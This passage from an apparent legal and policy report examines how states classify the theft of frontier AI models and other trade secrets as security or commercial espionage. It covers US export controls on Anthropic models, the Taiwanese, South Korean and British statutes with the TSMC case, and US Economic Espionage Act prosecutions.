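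The legal basis was also doubtful. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS had said that using software remotely, without receiving the code, is not an export. Mayer Brown points to a pending bill that would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that some in Congress thought BIS lacked it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported. He said the decision was based on the government's own assessment of the risks.

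Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that on June 26 Lutnick exempted a list of approved organizations and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that he withdrew the controls altogether on June 30, citing a new evaluation of the "diversion risks". DW reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. The company announced that Fable would be available worldwide again on July 1.

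The control therefore lasted 18 days, but it changed how companies see the voluntary framework. On June 26, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Kessler told Congress that developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they stay outside the process. The Center for American Progress says the result is effectively licensing.

### What China restricts

In August 2020, China's commerce and science ministries added several AI techniques, including speech recognition interfaces and personalized content recommendation, to the country's catalogue of technologies that companies need a license to export. The timing suggested an economic motive as much as a military one, because the US government was then pressing China's ByteDance to sell TikTok, whose most valuable part was its recommendation algorithm. Many companies must also pass a security assessment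 before they transfer data out of China, as Chander describes.

The restrictions on people are less formal. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to visit the United States, for fear that they might reveal confidential information. The Information reported soon afterwards that some employees of the AI company DeepSeek had to hand in their passports. Neither restriction was published as a rule, so they are better evidence of official anxiety than of a legal position.

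Beijing has let Chinese companies release near-frontier models openly. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, with the full weights due that month. Chinese officials would be unlikely to allow such releases if they considered every frontier model a military secret. They seem to guard particular people, techniques and deals instead.

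### From the victim's label to the thief's purpose

Officials wrote all the American documents to protect or promote American AI, and few of them cover why a foreign state would steal it.

| Document | Kind of statement | Status in December 2026 | What it contains about a thief's purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Legal category with a reporting duty | Revoked in January 2025 | Nothing beyond the harm a model could do |
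| NSM-25 (October 2024) | Instructions to agencies | Rescinded in June 2026 | A forecast that foreign states want American AI for security goals |
| Export rule on weights (January 2025) | Control | Unenforced from May 2025, reportedly repealed in November 2026 | A general wish to keep advanced AI from strategic competitors |
| AI Action Plan (July 2025) | Policy plan | Current | Hackers and insiders as threats, whatever their aims |
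| Order on covered frontier models (June 2, 2026) | Legal category with a voluntary procedure | In force | Theft by "adversaries", without their reasons |
| NSPM-11 (June 5, 2026) | Instructions to agencies | In force | Distillation as a threat, without the copier's reasons |
| Letter to Anthropic (June 12, 2026) | Control on two models | Withdrawn on June 30, 2026 | A risk of use by foreign military intelligence |

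Someone could still try to infer that every theft of a frontier model is security espionage. The victim's government calls the model a security asset because it is useful for war or intelligence. Every government wants such things for its own security, so a government that steals the model is acting for its security.

The conclusion does not follow, because a government can have a good reason to do something and do it for a different one. Suppose an industry ministry has a model's weights stolen so that a struggling online retailer can automate its customer service. The same weights might help an air force plan strikes, but nobody at the ministry thinks of that, and the air force never hears of the theft. The government had a security reason to steal the model, but that reason had no influence on the decision. Statements by the victim's government about the model's importance to national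 security would not change why the ministry had it stolen.

The label also does not always reflect military usefulness. Officials may want to protect intellectual property, keep a lead in world markets or gain influence over a company. Anthropic had quarreled with the administration earlier in 2026 over military uses of its models, and Just Security noted speculation that the government had singled the company out. The Center for American Progress thought the June action might have been legitimate but saw little reason to give the administration the benefit of the doubt. Kessler said BIS acted on the risks alone. Whatever the motive, Mythos would have been about as useful to a foreign army on June 11, when no control applied, as on June 13.

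A better reply in defense of the inference is that governments rarely steal technology through industry ministries acting alone. They use intelligence services and soldiers, who know what a frontier model can do. At least one official involved will nearly always have a security use in mind, so purely commercial theft by a government would almost never happen.

That is plausible, but it excludes a theft from the norm only under a sole-purpose test. A main-purpose or but-for test still depends on how much the commercial benefit counted in the decision to steal the model, and the label is not evidence of that. The reply is therefore an argument for the sole-purpose test, and governments have never publicly agreed on which test to use.

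The label "national security asset" also covers frontier models as a class, so it cannot help anyone tell a theft for an army from a theft for a retailer. If all frontier models are useful to armies, the stolen model is equally useful to them in both cases. At most, the label justifies more initial suspicion of a security motive than if, say, a paint formula had been stolen.

A narrower official finding can be more useful in working out why a thief took a particular model. The June letter concerned two named models and one kind of ability, finding and exploiting flaws in software. If a foreign service broke into a developer and took only the model with the strongest hacking abilities, leaving behind a better-selling one, its choice would point to a security purpose. The published finding would help investigators understand that choice, though the evidence about the thief would still come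 from what the thief did.

Documents from the thief's side are better evidence of purpose than anything the victim publishes. NSPM-11, for example, instructs the director of national intelligence to prioritize collecting and analyzing foreign AI technologies that threaten American "national security, economic security, and strategic competitiveness". If an American agency stole a Chinese model under that instruction, China's export catalogue would not be evidence of the agency's purpose. The instruction would be evidence of both a security purpose and a competitive one. It would not by itself prove a breach of the norm, because an agency can study a competitive threat without helping any company, and the ban on collecting trade secrets for companies' advantage still applies to signals intelligence.

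The lack of an official national security label also proves little about whether a theft is commercial espionage. Executive Order 14110 was revoked in January 2025, which ended the legal category it had created for frontier models. But a military service that stole model weights that February for its own hackers to use would still have been committing security espionage.

### Older and openly released models

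Whether a model loses its security label as it ages depends on the definition. NSM-25 defined frontier models by comparison with the best available, so each one stopped qualifying as better ones appeared. Executive Order 14110 defined its category by dangerous abilities and, for reporting, by a fixed amount of computing, so a model would have stayed in it regardless of its age. The National Security Agency sets the threshold for covered frontier models in secret, so it could be either relative or fixed. The letter to Anthropic named two models and did not cover the company's older ones.

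Publishing a model's weights takes them outside both the January 2025 rule, which covered only closed weights, and the norm against commercial espionage, which protects only confidential business information. A state that downloads a published model has not stolen it, even if it then gives the model to a weapons laboratory.

But publishing a model does not remove its military usefulness. Woodward and Rogoyski report a joint British and American assessment from July 2026 of Kimi K3's hacking abilities. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. In a separate test on 41 recent flaws in a widely used piece of browser software, Kimi K3 never managed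 to run code of its own choosing, while closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

The testers had switched off safeguards around the closed models, so the models they compared were closer to what a thief would get than to what an ordinary customer gets. Anyone who holds the weights can try to remove the safeguards. The gap between the best free model and a stolen one therefore roughly measures how much a theft would add to an army's abilities. That gap was large for the best closed models of July 2026, so a security motive for stealing them is easy to believe.

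The military argument is much weaker for an older closed model that is no better than a free one, because the army could have downloaded something just as good without risking exposure. A company might still want the older model, perhaps because it is cheap to run or unusually good at a task that customers pay for, so stealing it looks more commercial than stealing the newest model. But if the armed forces of the victim's country still rely on the older model, an intelligence service could also want a copy to search for its weaknesses in private.

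## Laws that make the theft of listed technologies a security crime

A legislature can make a thief's motive irrelevant by having officials list important technologies and making it a security crime to steal the secrets behind them. Such laws usually add a condition about where the secrets are going. Taiwan and South Korea have laws of this kind. The United Kingdom also treats some thefts of trade secrets as security crimes, but it uses no list and requires a link to a foreign state.

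### Taiwan's national core key technologies

Taiwan's legislature amended the National Security Act in 2022. Chinese competitors had been poaching engineers and stealing secrets from the island's chipmakers for years, as Taipei Times' *NSTC lists 22 technologies key to security* describes. The text in the official law database, 全國法規資料庫's *國家安全法* (2022), requires a prosecutor to prove four things:

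1. The information is a trade secret. People in the field do not generally know it, it has economic value because it is secret, and its owner took reasonable steps to protect it.
2. The secret belongs to a "national core key technology", meaning one on the official list.
3. The accused obtained it by theft, fraud, coercion, unauthorized copying or other improper means, or used or disclosed it without permission. Refusing the owner's request to delete it also counts, as does knowingly receiving it from someone who did any of these things.
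4. The accused either acted for a foreign state or intended the secret to be used abroad.

The last element separates two offenses. Someone who acts for a foreign country, China, Hong Kong, Macau, a hostile foreign force or a body that one of them controls commits economic espionage, punishable by 5 to 12 years in prison. Someone who only intended the secret to be used outside Taiwan faces 3 to 10 years, even if no government was involved. Both offenses apply whether the recipient wanted the secret for military or commercial use.

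The Act also covers conduct that the 2015 norm omits or leaves unclear. It applies to methods other than hacking, such as photographing a screen, and expressly punishes knowing receipt.

Taiwan's cabinet decides what goes on the list, under procedures set by the National Science and Technology Council, and sends it to the legislature for the record. A technology qualifies only if its loss abroad would seriously damage national security, industrial competitiveness or economic development. It must also either require control for reasons such as defense, treaties or critical infrastructure, or be likely to give Taiwan a leading technology or a large gain for an important industry. The cabinet can therefore list a technology on purely economic grounds, and stealing it is still a national security crime.

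The first list, in December 2023, had 22 items in fields such as defense, space, agriculture, chips and information security, according to *Investing In... 2026* (Mao, Yu and Tien, 2026). It has since grown to 42. In November 2026 the council proposed 46, with additions and changes in several fields, including AI, and planned to publish the final version by the end of the year, according to 三立新聞網 (SETN, 2026). It is unclear whether the list would cover a frontier model, since an item on AI might concern chips or a particular application. The statute would allow the cabinet to list model weights or training methods, because a leading model easily meets the economic criterion.

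### The TSMC secrets and Tokyo Electron

The first judgments under these provisions concerned the 2-nanometer process of TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker. This process is TSMC's most advanced way of making chips. Tokyo Electron, a Japanese firm that supplies TSMC with machines, stood to gain. This surprised people because earlier attempts to take Taiwanese chip technology had usually been linked to China (Fortune, 2025).

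Chen Li-ming, an engineer, had left TSMC for Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary. Prosecutors said that between 2023 and 2025 he repeatedly asked former colleagues for technical secrets to help his new employer improve its etching machines, which carve patterns into silicon. Tokyo Electron wanted TSMC, both the victim of the theft and the intended customer, to approve the machines for mass production of 2-nanometer chips.

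In *台積電洩密案之營業秘密保護討論*, the law professor Chang Chung-hsin (章, 2026) recounts how the leak reportedly happened. A TSMC employee met Chen at a Starbucks near the science park in Hsinchu, logged in to the company's system with his own valid account, and let Chen photograph the screen page by page. The login looked normal, but the regular clicking from page to page set off an alarm. TSMC complained to prosecutors on July 8, 2025, and seven weeks later they indicted Chen and two TSMC engineers, Wu Ping-chun and Ko Yi-ping.

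In December prosecutors also charged the subsidiary. They had no positive evidence that it took part, Chang writes, so they relied on a rule that makes a company liable for crimes its staff commit at work unless it did its utmost to prevent them. The subsidiary's internal rules contained only general warnings. While checking the subsidiary's defenses, investigators found more TSMC secrets on its cloud drive. This led in January 2026 to further charges against Chen and to charges against Chen Wei-chieh, another TSMC engineer, and Lu Yi-yin, a Tokyo Electron employee accused of deleting evidence.

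The Intellectual Property and Commercial Court gave its verdict on April 27, 2026. Hsieh (謝, 2026), in *台積電洩密案 2前工程師各判10年、6年定讞*, lists the outcome:

| Defendant | Main offense | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Chen Li-ming | Five offenses, including taking trade secrets for use abroad | 10 years |
| Chen Wei-chieh | Taking secrets of a listed technology for use abroad | 6 years |
| Wu Ping-chun | Taking ordinary and listed secrets for use abroad | 3 years |
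| Ko Yi-ping | Taking secrets of a listed technology for use abroad | 2 years |
| Lu Yi-yin | Destroying evidence | 10 months, suspended |
| Tokyo Electron's subsidiary | Failing to prevent its employee's crimes | Penalty suspended for three years, with NT$100 million to pay to TSMC and NT$50 million to the treasury |

The company's payments total about US$4.8 million. According to Chen (2026), in *TSMC 2nm leak case results in NT$150M fine for TEL*, Tokyo Electron maintained that no confidential data had leaked. On July 30 the Supreme Court rejected the appeals of the two defendants named Chen, which made their sentences final. Lu's appeal was still pending.

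None of the engineers' convictions required proof that they had acted for Japan, and there is no sign that the Japanese government wanted the secrets. WOKV reported that the judge said Chen had copied the material to help Tokyo Electron. Under the 2015 norm, the theft would not be commercial espionage, because no state conducted or supported it. It was still a national security crime in Taiwan because of what the engineers took and where they meant it to be used.

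Chang concludes that the law does not distinguish between hostile forces and allies, although its supporters promoted it as a defense against China. Prosecutors did not charge anyone with taking listed technology to China until July 2026, when they indicted four former TSMC employees (Chen, 2026, *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national core tech espionage case*).

Chang also considers a former TSMC senior vice president who joined Intel in 2025 and whom prosecutors were investigating at the time. He argues that if the man took 2-nanometer secrets and used them at Intel, this might even be economic espionage, the more serious offense, because the US government owns about 10 percent of the company. That seems doubtful, because the Act requires a foreign state to have established the organization or to control it in substance, and a 10 percent stake rarely gives control.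 But the Act's text would not exempt an American body that the US government did control.

Treating the theft as a security crime also takes decisions away from the owner of the secret. Prosecutors dropped the case against one TSMC employee who had helped Chen, because he had not intended any use abroad and TSMC had not filed a complaint against him. In ordinary trade secret theft within Taiwan, the victim can choose to spare a minor participant, for example in return for cooperation, but it has no such choice when the technology is listed. Chang writes that companies had asked for that choice in all trade secret cases, but the government refused in order to protect the national interest. He had titled an earlier article on the new offense *保護？還是管制？* ("Protection or control?"; 章, 2023). Some of the accompanying rules are plainly controls. For example, people who work on government-funded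 research into listed technologies, or did so in the past three years, need approval before entering mainland China.

### South Korea's national core technologies

South Korea has had a similar system since 2007, under its Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology. The industry minister designates "national core technologies" after a government committee deliberates. The Act defines these as technologies of high economic value or growth potential whose leak abroad could seriously harm both national security and the economy. On its face, this definition is narrower than Taiwan's, which accepts economic harm alone.

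For the most serious offense, a prosecutor must show that the technology is on the list and that the accused obtained, used or disclosed it improperly, for example by theft or in breach of a duty of confidentiality. Until July 2025 the prosecutor also had to show that the accused acted so that the technology would be used abroad, but since then it has been enough to show that the accused knew it would be. The prosecutor does not have to show that a foreign government was involved. The minimum sentence is three years.

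In February 2025 the Seoul Central District Court, ruling at first instance, sentenced Kim, a former Samsung Electronics department head, to seven years in prison and fined him 200 million won. He had passed manufacturing information for Samsung's 18-nanometer DRAM, a type of memory chip, to the Chinese chipmaker CXMT. The court could convict him without deciding whether Chinese officials knowingly supported the theft, which a court applying the 2015 norm would have had to consider because CXMT has received money from the city of Hefei.

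The Korean list has been organized by industry, with fields such as chips, displays, shipbuilding, nuclear power and robots. Through 2024 it had no separate field for AI, but the definition is broad enough for the minister to add frontier models. Their developers would then need government approval to export models developed with state research money and would have to report other exports in advance.

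### The British offense without a list

Section 2 of the United Kingdom's National Security Act 2023 applies to trade secrets on any subject. The accused must have obtained, copied, recorded, kept or disclosed the secret, or given someone access to it, without authority, and must have known or had reason to know that they lacked authority. The conduct must also meet the "foreign power condition". The maximum sentence is 14 years.

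A person meets that condition if they intend to benefit a foreign power, or if they act for or on behalf of one and know, or ought to know, that they are doing so. Acting on behalf of a foreign power includes acting under its direction, with its agreement, or with money it provided for the purpose. Foreign powers include governments, their agencies and governing parties, with no exception for allies. A private company is not a foreign power, so stealing for one is not enough unless a government is also involved.

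A court decides whether the information is a trade secret. No official has to list it first, though in England and Wales the Attorney General must consent to a prosecution. A frontier model's unpublished weights would very probably qualify as trade secrets already, because outsiders do not have them and they would lose value if competitors obtained them.

The British definition also covers information that one would reasonably expect someone to protect, even if nobody did. In Taiwan, however, the court must find that the owner took reasonable protective measures. TSMC could point to restricted access and detailed monitoring. A developer that left its weights on a poorly guarded server might be protected by the British Act but not by Taiwan's.

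### The six test cases under these laws

The table shows the likely results in the six test cases, assuming that Taiwan and South Korea put frontier models on their lists and that the victim in each case is a developer in the country whose law applies.

| Case | Taiwan | South Korea | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival lab in the same country | Ordinary trade secret crime, unless the lab intends use abroad or acts for a foreign state | A lesser offense than a leak abroad | Outside section 2 unless a foreign power is involved |
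| Employee who founds a company abroad | Security crime, 3 to 10 years | At least 3 years | Section 2 applies only with a link to a foreign power |
| Spy service supplying a private firm | Economic espionage, 5 to 12 years | At least 3 years | Up to 14 years |
| Military taking a model for its own use | Economic espionage, 5 to 12 years | At least 3 years | Up to 14 years |
| Allied government helping its national champion | Economic espionage, 5 to 12 years | At least 3 years | Up to 14 years |
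| Private firm distilling a model | Doubtful, because the developer sells the answers | Doubtful for the same reason | Doubtful, and a foreign power must be involved |

Even if a law listed AI models, a prosecutor would still have to show that someone who copied a model through distillation had obtained protected technology improperly.

Each law gives the same result for the spy service, the military and the ally, whatever each wanted the model for. Prosecutors would have much less to prove about motive, so they would not need the files that show how officials ranked sales against defense. They would still have to identify and catch a thief, which is hard when the thief works for a foreign service.

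As a tradeoff, a conviction under these laws no longer shows whether the thief was helping a competitor or spying for a state's security. Taiwan partly keeps the distinction by punishing theft for a foreign state more heavily, but the offense is the same whether the state wants the technology for its software companies or its army. The British law also separates thefts backed by a foreign power from purely private ones, regardless of what the foreign power wanted. For South Korea's most serious offense, a court does not even have to establish whether a state was involved.

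A government accusing another of breaking the 2015 norm could therefore not rely on such a conviction alone. The accused government could not cite it as proof that the theft was ordinary security espionage either, since Chen Li-ming is serving ten years under a national security law for trying to help a supplier sell more machines.

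## How American prosecutors classified state-linked theft before AI

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two federal crimes that apply to trade secrets of every kind and differ mainly in whom the theft is meant to benefit. American federal law has no list of protected technologies like Taiwan's or South Korea's. Prosecutors have charged the two crimes in cases involving aircraft designs, paint pigment and wind turbine software. Their charging decisions show what American officials counted as economic espionage before AI became a target.

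### The two crimes

Both crimes cover the same acts. Under the official text, *Economic espionage* in the U.S. Code, it is illegal to steal a trade secret, to copy, photograph, download or send it without authorization, or to receive it knowing that someone stole it. Attempts and conspiracies count too. The differences lie in the other elements and the penalties:

| | Section 1831: economic espionage | Section 1832: theft of trade secrets |
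|---|---|---|
| Beneficiary | A foreign government, foreign instrumentality or foreign agent | Anyone other than the owner |
| Kind of benefit | Any | Economic |
| What the thief must intend or know | That the theft will benefit that foreign body | That the theft will injure the owner; the thief must also intend the economic benefit |
| Link to commerce | None | The secret relates to a product or service used in, or intended for, interstate or foreign commerce |
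| Maximum for a person | 15 years and $5 million | 10 years and a fine |
| Maximum for an organization | $10 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater | $5 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater |

Congress added the words "intended for" in December 2012. Earlier that year, an appeals court had overturned the conviction of a Goldman Sachs programmer because the trading software he copied was used only inside the bank. The broader wording makes it easier to prosecute the theft of an AI model that its developer has not yet released.

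A "foreign instrumentality" is any organization, including a company, that is "substantially owned, controlled, sponsored, commanded, managed, or dominated by a foreign government". The Justice Department's *18 U.S.C. § 1831 Element Four*, part of a manual for prosecutors, quotes the Senate's explanation of "substantially". The test is whether the government directs the company's activities in practice. A majority stake does not by itself make a company an instrumentality, and a 10 percent stake does not rule it out.

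Under Section 1831, the benefit can be strategic, tactical or reputational as well as economic, so the section covers theft for a foreign army or a state-owned paint company. The Act exempts otherwise lawful activity by American government bodies, so it does not stop American agencies from stealing foreign companies' secrets.

Under the Justice Department's *Economic Espionage* policy, prosecutors need approval from the head of the department's National Security Division to bring a section 1831 charge. Each such charge therefore partly reflects that official's judgment about what kind of theft took place.

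### Aircraft secrets

Dongfan Chung, a former Boeing engineer, comes closest to the traditional idea of a spy. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organization, includes him in its survey of Chinese espionage. He took secrets about the Space Shuttle, the C-17 military transport plane and the Delta IV rocket, and prosecutors determined that he had acted on Chinese orders since at least 1979. In 2008 they charged him with economic espionage and acting as a foreign agent. A judge convicted him in 2009 and later sentenced him to more than 15 years in prison.

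Su Bin, a Chinese businessman in the aviation trade, went after even more sensitive technology but was never convicted of economic espionage. He worked with hackers in China who broke into Boeing's network, and their targets included data on the C-17 and on the F-22 and F-35 fighters. Su admitted that he had hoped to profit from selling the stolen data. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to conspiring to hack computers and to export military data illegally, and a judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* explains that other laws often cover the same conduct as the Economic Espionage Act. Arms export law is useful to prosecutors because they need to show only that the data was restricted, not which government would gain from it.

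Xu Yanjun, an intelligence officer and deputy division director in the Jiangsu branch of China's Ministry of State Security, tried to obtain GE Aviation's designs for the fan blades and casings of airliner engines. The Washington Times (2020) reported that American intelligence believed his branch collected aerospace technology for the Chinese military. But China also wanted engines for its own airliners. Belgium extradited him to the United States to face charges under both sections. A jury convicted him in 2021 and a judge sentenced him to 20 years, but he returned to China in a prisoner exchange in 2024.

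Xu's case is the closest of the three to the theft of a frontier model, because the engine technology could help both an airline supplier and an air force. The jury needed to find only that he meant to benefit the Chinese state or a body it controlled, and to take the secrets for someone's economic benefit. It did not have to decide whether the commercial or the military use mattered more.

### Pigment, solar panels and wind turbines

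Titanium dioxide is a white pigment used in paint and many other products. DuPont had an efficient process for making it that Chinese companies had been unable to match. According to the indictment described in Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, Chinese officials made this process a development priority in the early 1990s and enlisted Walter Liew, an engineer in California, to obtain it. Liew recruited DuPont employees and, between 1998 and 2011, signed contracts worth about $28 million with the Pangang companies, a Chinese state-owned group. The group allegedly used DuPont's secrets to design production lines.

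A jury convicted Liew of economic espionage in 2014, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years. According to *Prosecutions Under the EEA* (2020), one aim of the conspiracy was to help build a factory that could make 100,000 tons of pigment. The pigment had no obvious military importance, but prosecutors could treat the theft as economic espionage because the customers belonged to the Chinese state.

Pangang was the first company owned by the Chinese government to face charges under the Act. Its lawyers spent years disputing how prosecutors could deliver a summons to a company with no American office, and claimed the immunity that foreign states have in American courts. An appeals court rejected the immunity claim in 2021 because the Chinese government did not directly own a majority of the companies, and rejected another version of the claim in 2025. A company can therefore count as a government's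 instrumentality under section 1831 without sharing that government's immunity.

The trial finally began on July 7, 2026. Six days later the Justice Department dropped the charges without giving a reason, and it cannot bring them again. Manuel Medrano, a former federal prosecutor, called this "unprecedented and anomalous" in the Daily Journal's *DOJ's midtrial exit from Pangang case raises questions, former prosecutors say* (2026). Late in the case, the government had disclosed that it had FBI interview notes it had said did not exist. But in Munger, Tolles & Olson's *David Ryan Quoted in MLex on DOJ's Midtrial Dismissal* (2026), the lawyer David Ryan warned against assuming that this disclosure caused the dismissal, because formal interview reports usually contain the same substance as the notes. Since the reason for the dismissal is unknown, it is poor evidence about whether stealing a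 commercial process for a state-owned company is economic espionage, and it does not undo Liew's conviction.

In May 2014, the Justice Department indicted five officers of Unit 61398, a Chinese military hacking unit. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (Tromblay, 2025) lists some of their targets. The officers sought technology from Westinghouse, which builds nuclear reactors, and Alcoa's internal discussions of a partnership with a Chinese state-owned company. They also sought business information from SolarWorld, a solar panel maker, including messages to its lawyers. SolarWorld was then in litigation over Chinese rivals' allegedly unfair prices.

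Such messages would be very useful to the rival solar companies and of little use to an army. The norm describes this case better than any of the others, because soldiers allegedly stole to help companies. The charges included economic espionage, but the officers stayed out of American custody and no court has tested the evidence.

Sinovel, a Chinese maker of wind turbines, took source code from its American supplier AMSC. The software controlled the flow of electricity from turbines to the grid, and a copy let Sinovel equip its turbines without paying AMSC. Although a state-owned company was among Sinovel's main shareholders, prosecutors charged Sinovel with ordinary trade secret theft and wire fraud. Those charges did not require them to prove that the Chinese government controlled Sinovel or had any interest in the code. A jury convicted Sinovel in 2018, and it paid a $1.5 million fine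 in addition to a settlement with AMSC.

American prosecutors charged Fujian Jinhua, a state-owned chipmaker, with economic espionage over memory chip secrets from Micron. In February 2024, a judge in a non-jury trial acquitted the company on all charges because prosecutors had not proved that it misappropriated Micron's data, according to The Star's *Chinese chip maker cleared in US criminal case* (2024). The Commerce Department had blacklisted the company as a national security threat more than five years earlier, but that did not help prove the theft.

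### The "volunteer spy" in United States v. Zheng

Most of these defendants worked for a foreign government or sold to a company owned by one. It was less clear whether section 1831 also applied to someone who stole on his own initiative. The Second Circuit Court of Appeals answered that question in *United States v. Zheng* in August 2024.

Xiaoqing Zheng designed seals for steam turbines at General Electric (GE) in New York State. From about 2016 he helped run two start-ups in China that developed turbine seals. He told GE about one of them, and GE warned him not to use its information there. But he encrypted GE files, hid them inside ordinary pictures and emailed the pictures to himself. One email, with the subject line "nice view", had a picture of a sunrise that contained 40 files. He also sent files to his nephew in China, who was his business partner.

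At trial, prosecutors showed the start-ups' close ties to the Chinese state. The two men had sought money from local governments, kept officials informed and advertised that their seals would fill a gap in China's technology. According to a message from the nephew, a provincial committee had approved a direct investment of 50 million, presumably yuan. Zheng's companies had also signed or drafted agreements with two public universities and a research institute belonging to a state-owned engine maker. A political scientist testified that Chinese industrial policy prioritized turbines and fields such as AI.

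Even with this evidence, the jury convicted Zheng only of conspiracy to commit economic espionage. It acquitted him on four other counts and could not agree on the remaining seven. On the conspiracy count, prosecutors had to show that the conspirators reasonably believed the files were trade secrets, but not that they actually were. The judge sentenced Zheng to 24 months, far below the 63 to 78 months that the sentencing guidelines recommended.

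Zheng argued on appeal that espionage requires a foreign government to sponsor or coordinate the theft. The *Annual Report to Congress on Foreign Collection and Industrial Espionage* had already called government sponsorship "a necessary requirement" in 1998. The Justice Department still tells prosecutors in its manual that they need evidence of government sponsorship or "coordinated intelligence activity" when the beneficiary is a business. The Ninth Circuit's guidance for trial judges in the western states, *Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, also reserves its jury instruction for cases with such evidence.

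The Second Circuit disagreed. Section 1831 mentions a foreign government only as the thief's intended beneficiary, so the government need not do anything. The court wrote that "a volunteer spy is just as guilty" as one whom a foreign government recruits. The judges traced the confusion to a 1996 Senate statement that agencies should not use section 1831 against foreign corporations without evidence of "foreign government sponsored or coordinated intelligence activity". They concluded that the senators wanted to protect companies with no link to a state. A government must therefore have a substantial connection to the company that benefits, but it need not be connected to the theft.

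The court also found enough evidence that Zheng meant to benefit the Chinese government or its instrumentalities. A jury could reasonably have treated the universities, the research institute and even his own start-ups as instrumentalities. Zheng also hoped to make money, but a person can intend to benefit both himself and a government. A profit motive therefore does not rule out a conviction under section 1831, even if profit is the main aim.

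The ruling is broad, but it does not make every subsidized Chinese start-up an instrumentality. An appeals court asks only whether a rational jury could have reached its verdict, and another jury could weigh the same grants and official visits differently. Some of the evidence the court relied on for sponsorship was also rather thin, such as the expert's general statement that the line between public and private organizations in China is "very blurred", which would apply to almost any large technology company there. The Second Circuit's decisions bind federal courts only in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, though the Sixth Circuit had reached a similar result in 2023 about a defendant's joint venture with a Chinese chemical company.

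### The beneficiary and the technology

Across these cases, a secret's military value did little to determine the charge. The last column applies the norm as if it had existed at the time and covered every method of theft.

| Case | What the thief wanted | Main beneficiary | Main charge | Result under the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chung | Space and military aircraft secrets | Chinese government | Section 1831 | Mostly security espionage |
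| Su Bin | Military aircraft data | Buyers in China | Hacking and illegal arms exports | Commercial only if a state backed him in order to help companies |
| Xu | Airliner engine technology | Chinese government and aviation industry | Sections 1831 and 1832 | Depends on the test for mixed purposes |
| Liew and Pangang | White pigment process | State-owned companies | Section 1831 | Commercial, if officials knew of the theft |
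| Unit 61398 | Business and industrial secrets | Chinese companies | Section 1831 | Commercial, if the allegations are true |
| Sinovel | Wind turbine software | Sinovel | Section 1832 | Outside the norm without government involvement |
| Zheng | Turbine seal designs | His start-ups and state bodies | Section 1831 | Outside the norm unless officials knew of the theft |

Prosecutors classified the theft of pigment technology in Liew as espionage, while the conviction over fighter aircraft data rested on other laws. Technology also makes it hard to explain why they treated Liew and Sinovel differently, since both stole industrial know-how with plain commercial uses. Liew's customers were clearly state companies, whereas prosecutors would have had to argue that Sinovel was one.

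Prosecutors choose charges based not only on who benefits from the theft but also on what they can prove most easily. In 2023 they accused two former software engineers of taking source code from American technology companies for Chinese competitors. Officials praised the arrests for keeping technology away from the Chinese government, but, as the law firm Orrick (2023) pointed out, the charges were under section 1832. A section 1832 charge is therefore weak evidence that no foreign state was involved.

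A section 1831 conviction is weak evidence that a state broke the norm. It can result from espionage that governments tolerate, as with Chung, or from a theft that no official knew about. Zheng's local backers may have supported his business in good faith, and the court did not have to determine whether they had. Only some of these cases, such as the one against Unit 61398, involve what the norm forbids.

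Officials and politicians have used the term "economic espionage" even more broadly. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *DOJ China Related Cases Since January 2018* (2020) lists ordinary trade secret cases under the heading "Economic Espionage". The law professor Elizabeth Rowe found that officials had labeled prominent university professors spies without charging any of them with economic espionage. Dreyfuss and Lobel (2016), in *Economic Espionage as Reality or Rhetoric*, argue that the government's case for stronger trade secret protection relies heavily on confusing private economic interests with national security.

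### How often prosecutors charge economic espionage

From 1996 to 2019, the government brought about 18 cases under section 1831 and 188 under section 1832, according to *Prosecutions Under the EEA*. Economic espionage accounted for roughly one case in eleven. According to the book, prosecutors prefer section 1832 even when there are signs of foreign involvement, because an intended benefit to a foreign state is much harder to prove than an economic benefit to somebody, and because the sentencing guidelines recommend similar sentences for both crimes.

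The number of prosecutions varies with the counting method. Hsu and Nakashima (2019), in *Trial of Houston businessman stirs debate over U.S. crackdown*, cite a Syracuse University research center that found only 22 prosecutions under the whole Act between 2013 and April 2019. The book counts 47 for 2013 to 2018 alone. Both counts are too small to show much about year-to-year trends.

Justice Department officials told Hsu and Nakashima that more than 90 percent of indictments since 2011 for economic espionage to benefit a state involved China, though not all included proof that Beijing had directed the theft. More than two thirds of ordinary trade secret cases also involved China.

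Over a longer period, domestic disputes were more common. *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"* (Kim, 2018) examined a random sample of 136 cases under the Act from 1997 to 2015. In 48 percent, the thief allegedly meant to benefit an American company or person, and in 34 percent a Chinese entity. But Perkins Coie, a law firm, found that the share of federal trade secret cases with an alleged foreign recipient rose from 45 percent in 2009 to more than 83 percent by 2015.

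Kim also found that 21 percent of defendants with Chinese names were never proven guilty of espionage or another serious crime, compared with 11 percent of those with Western names. In a case outside the sample, prosecutors accused the physicist Xiaoxing Xi of sending China the plans of a secret device. They dropped the charges after learning that the plans showed a different, publicly documented device. Kim accepts that some of the disparity may have innocent explanations but suspects that prosecutors read ambiguous evidence less generously when the accused is Asian. If so, an accusation that a theft was meant to help China deserves some caution until a court has examined it.

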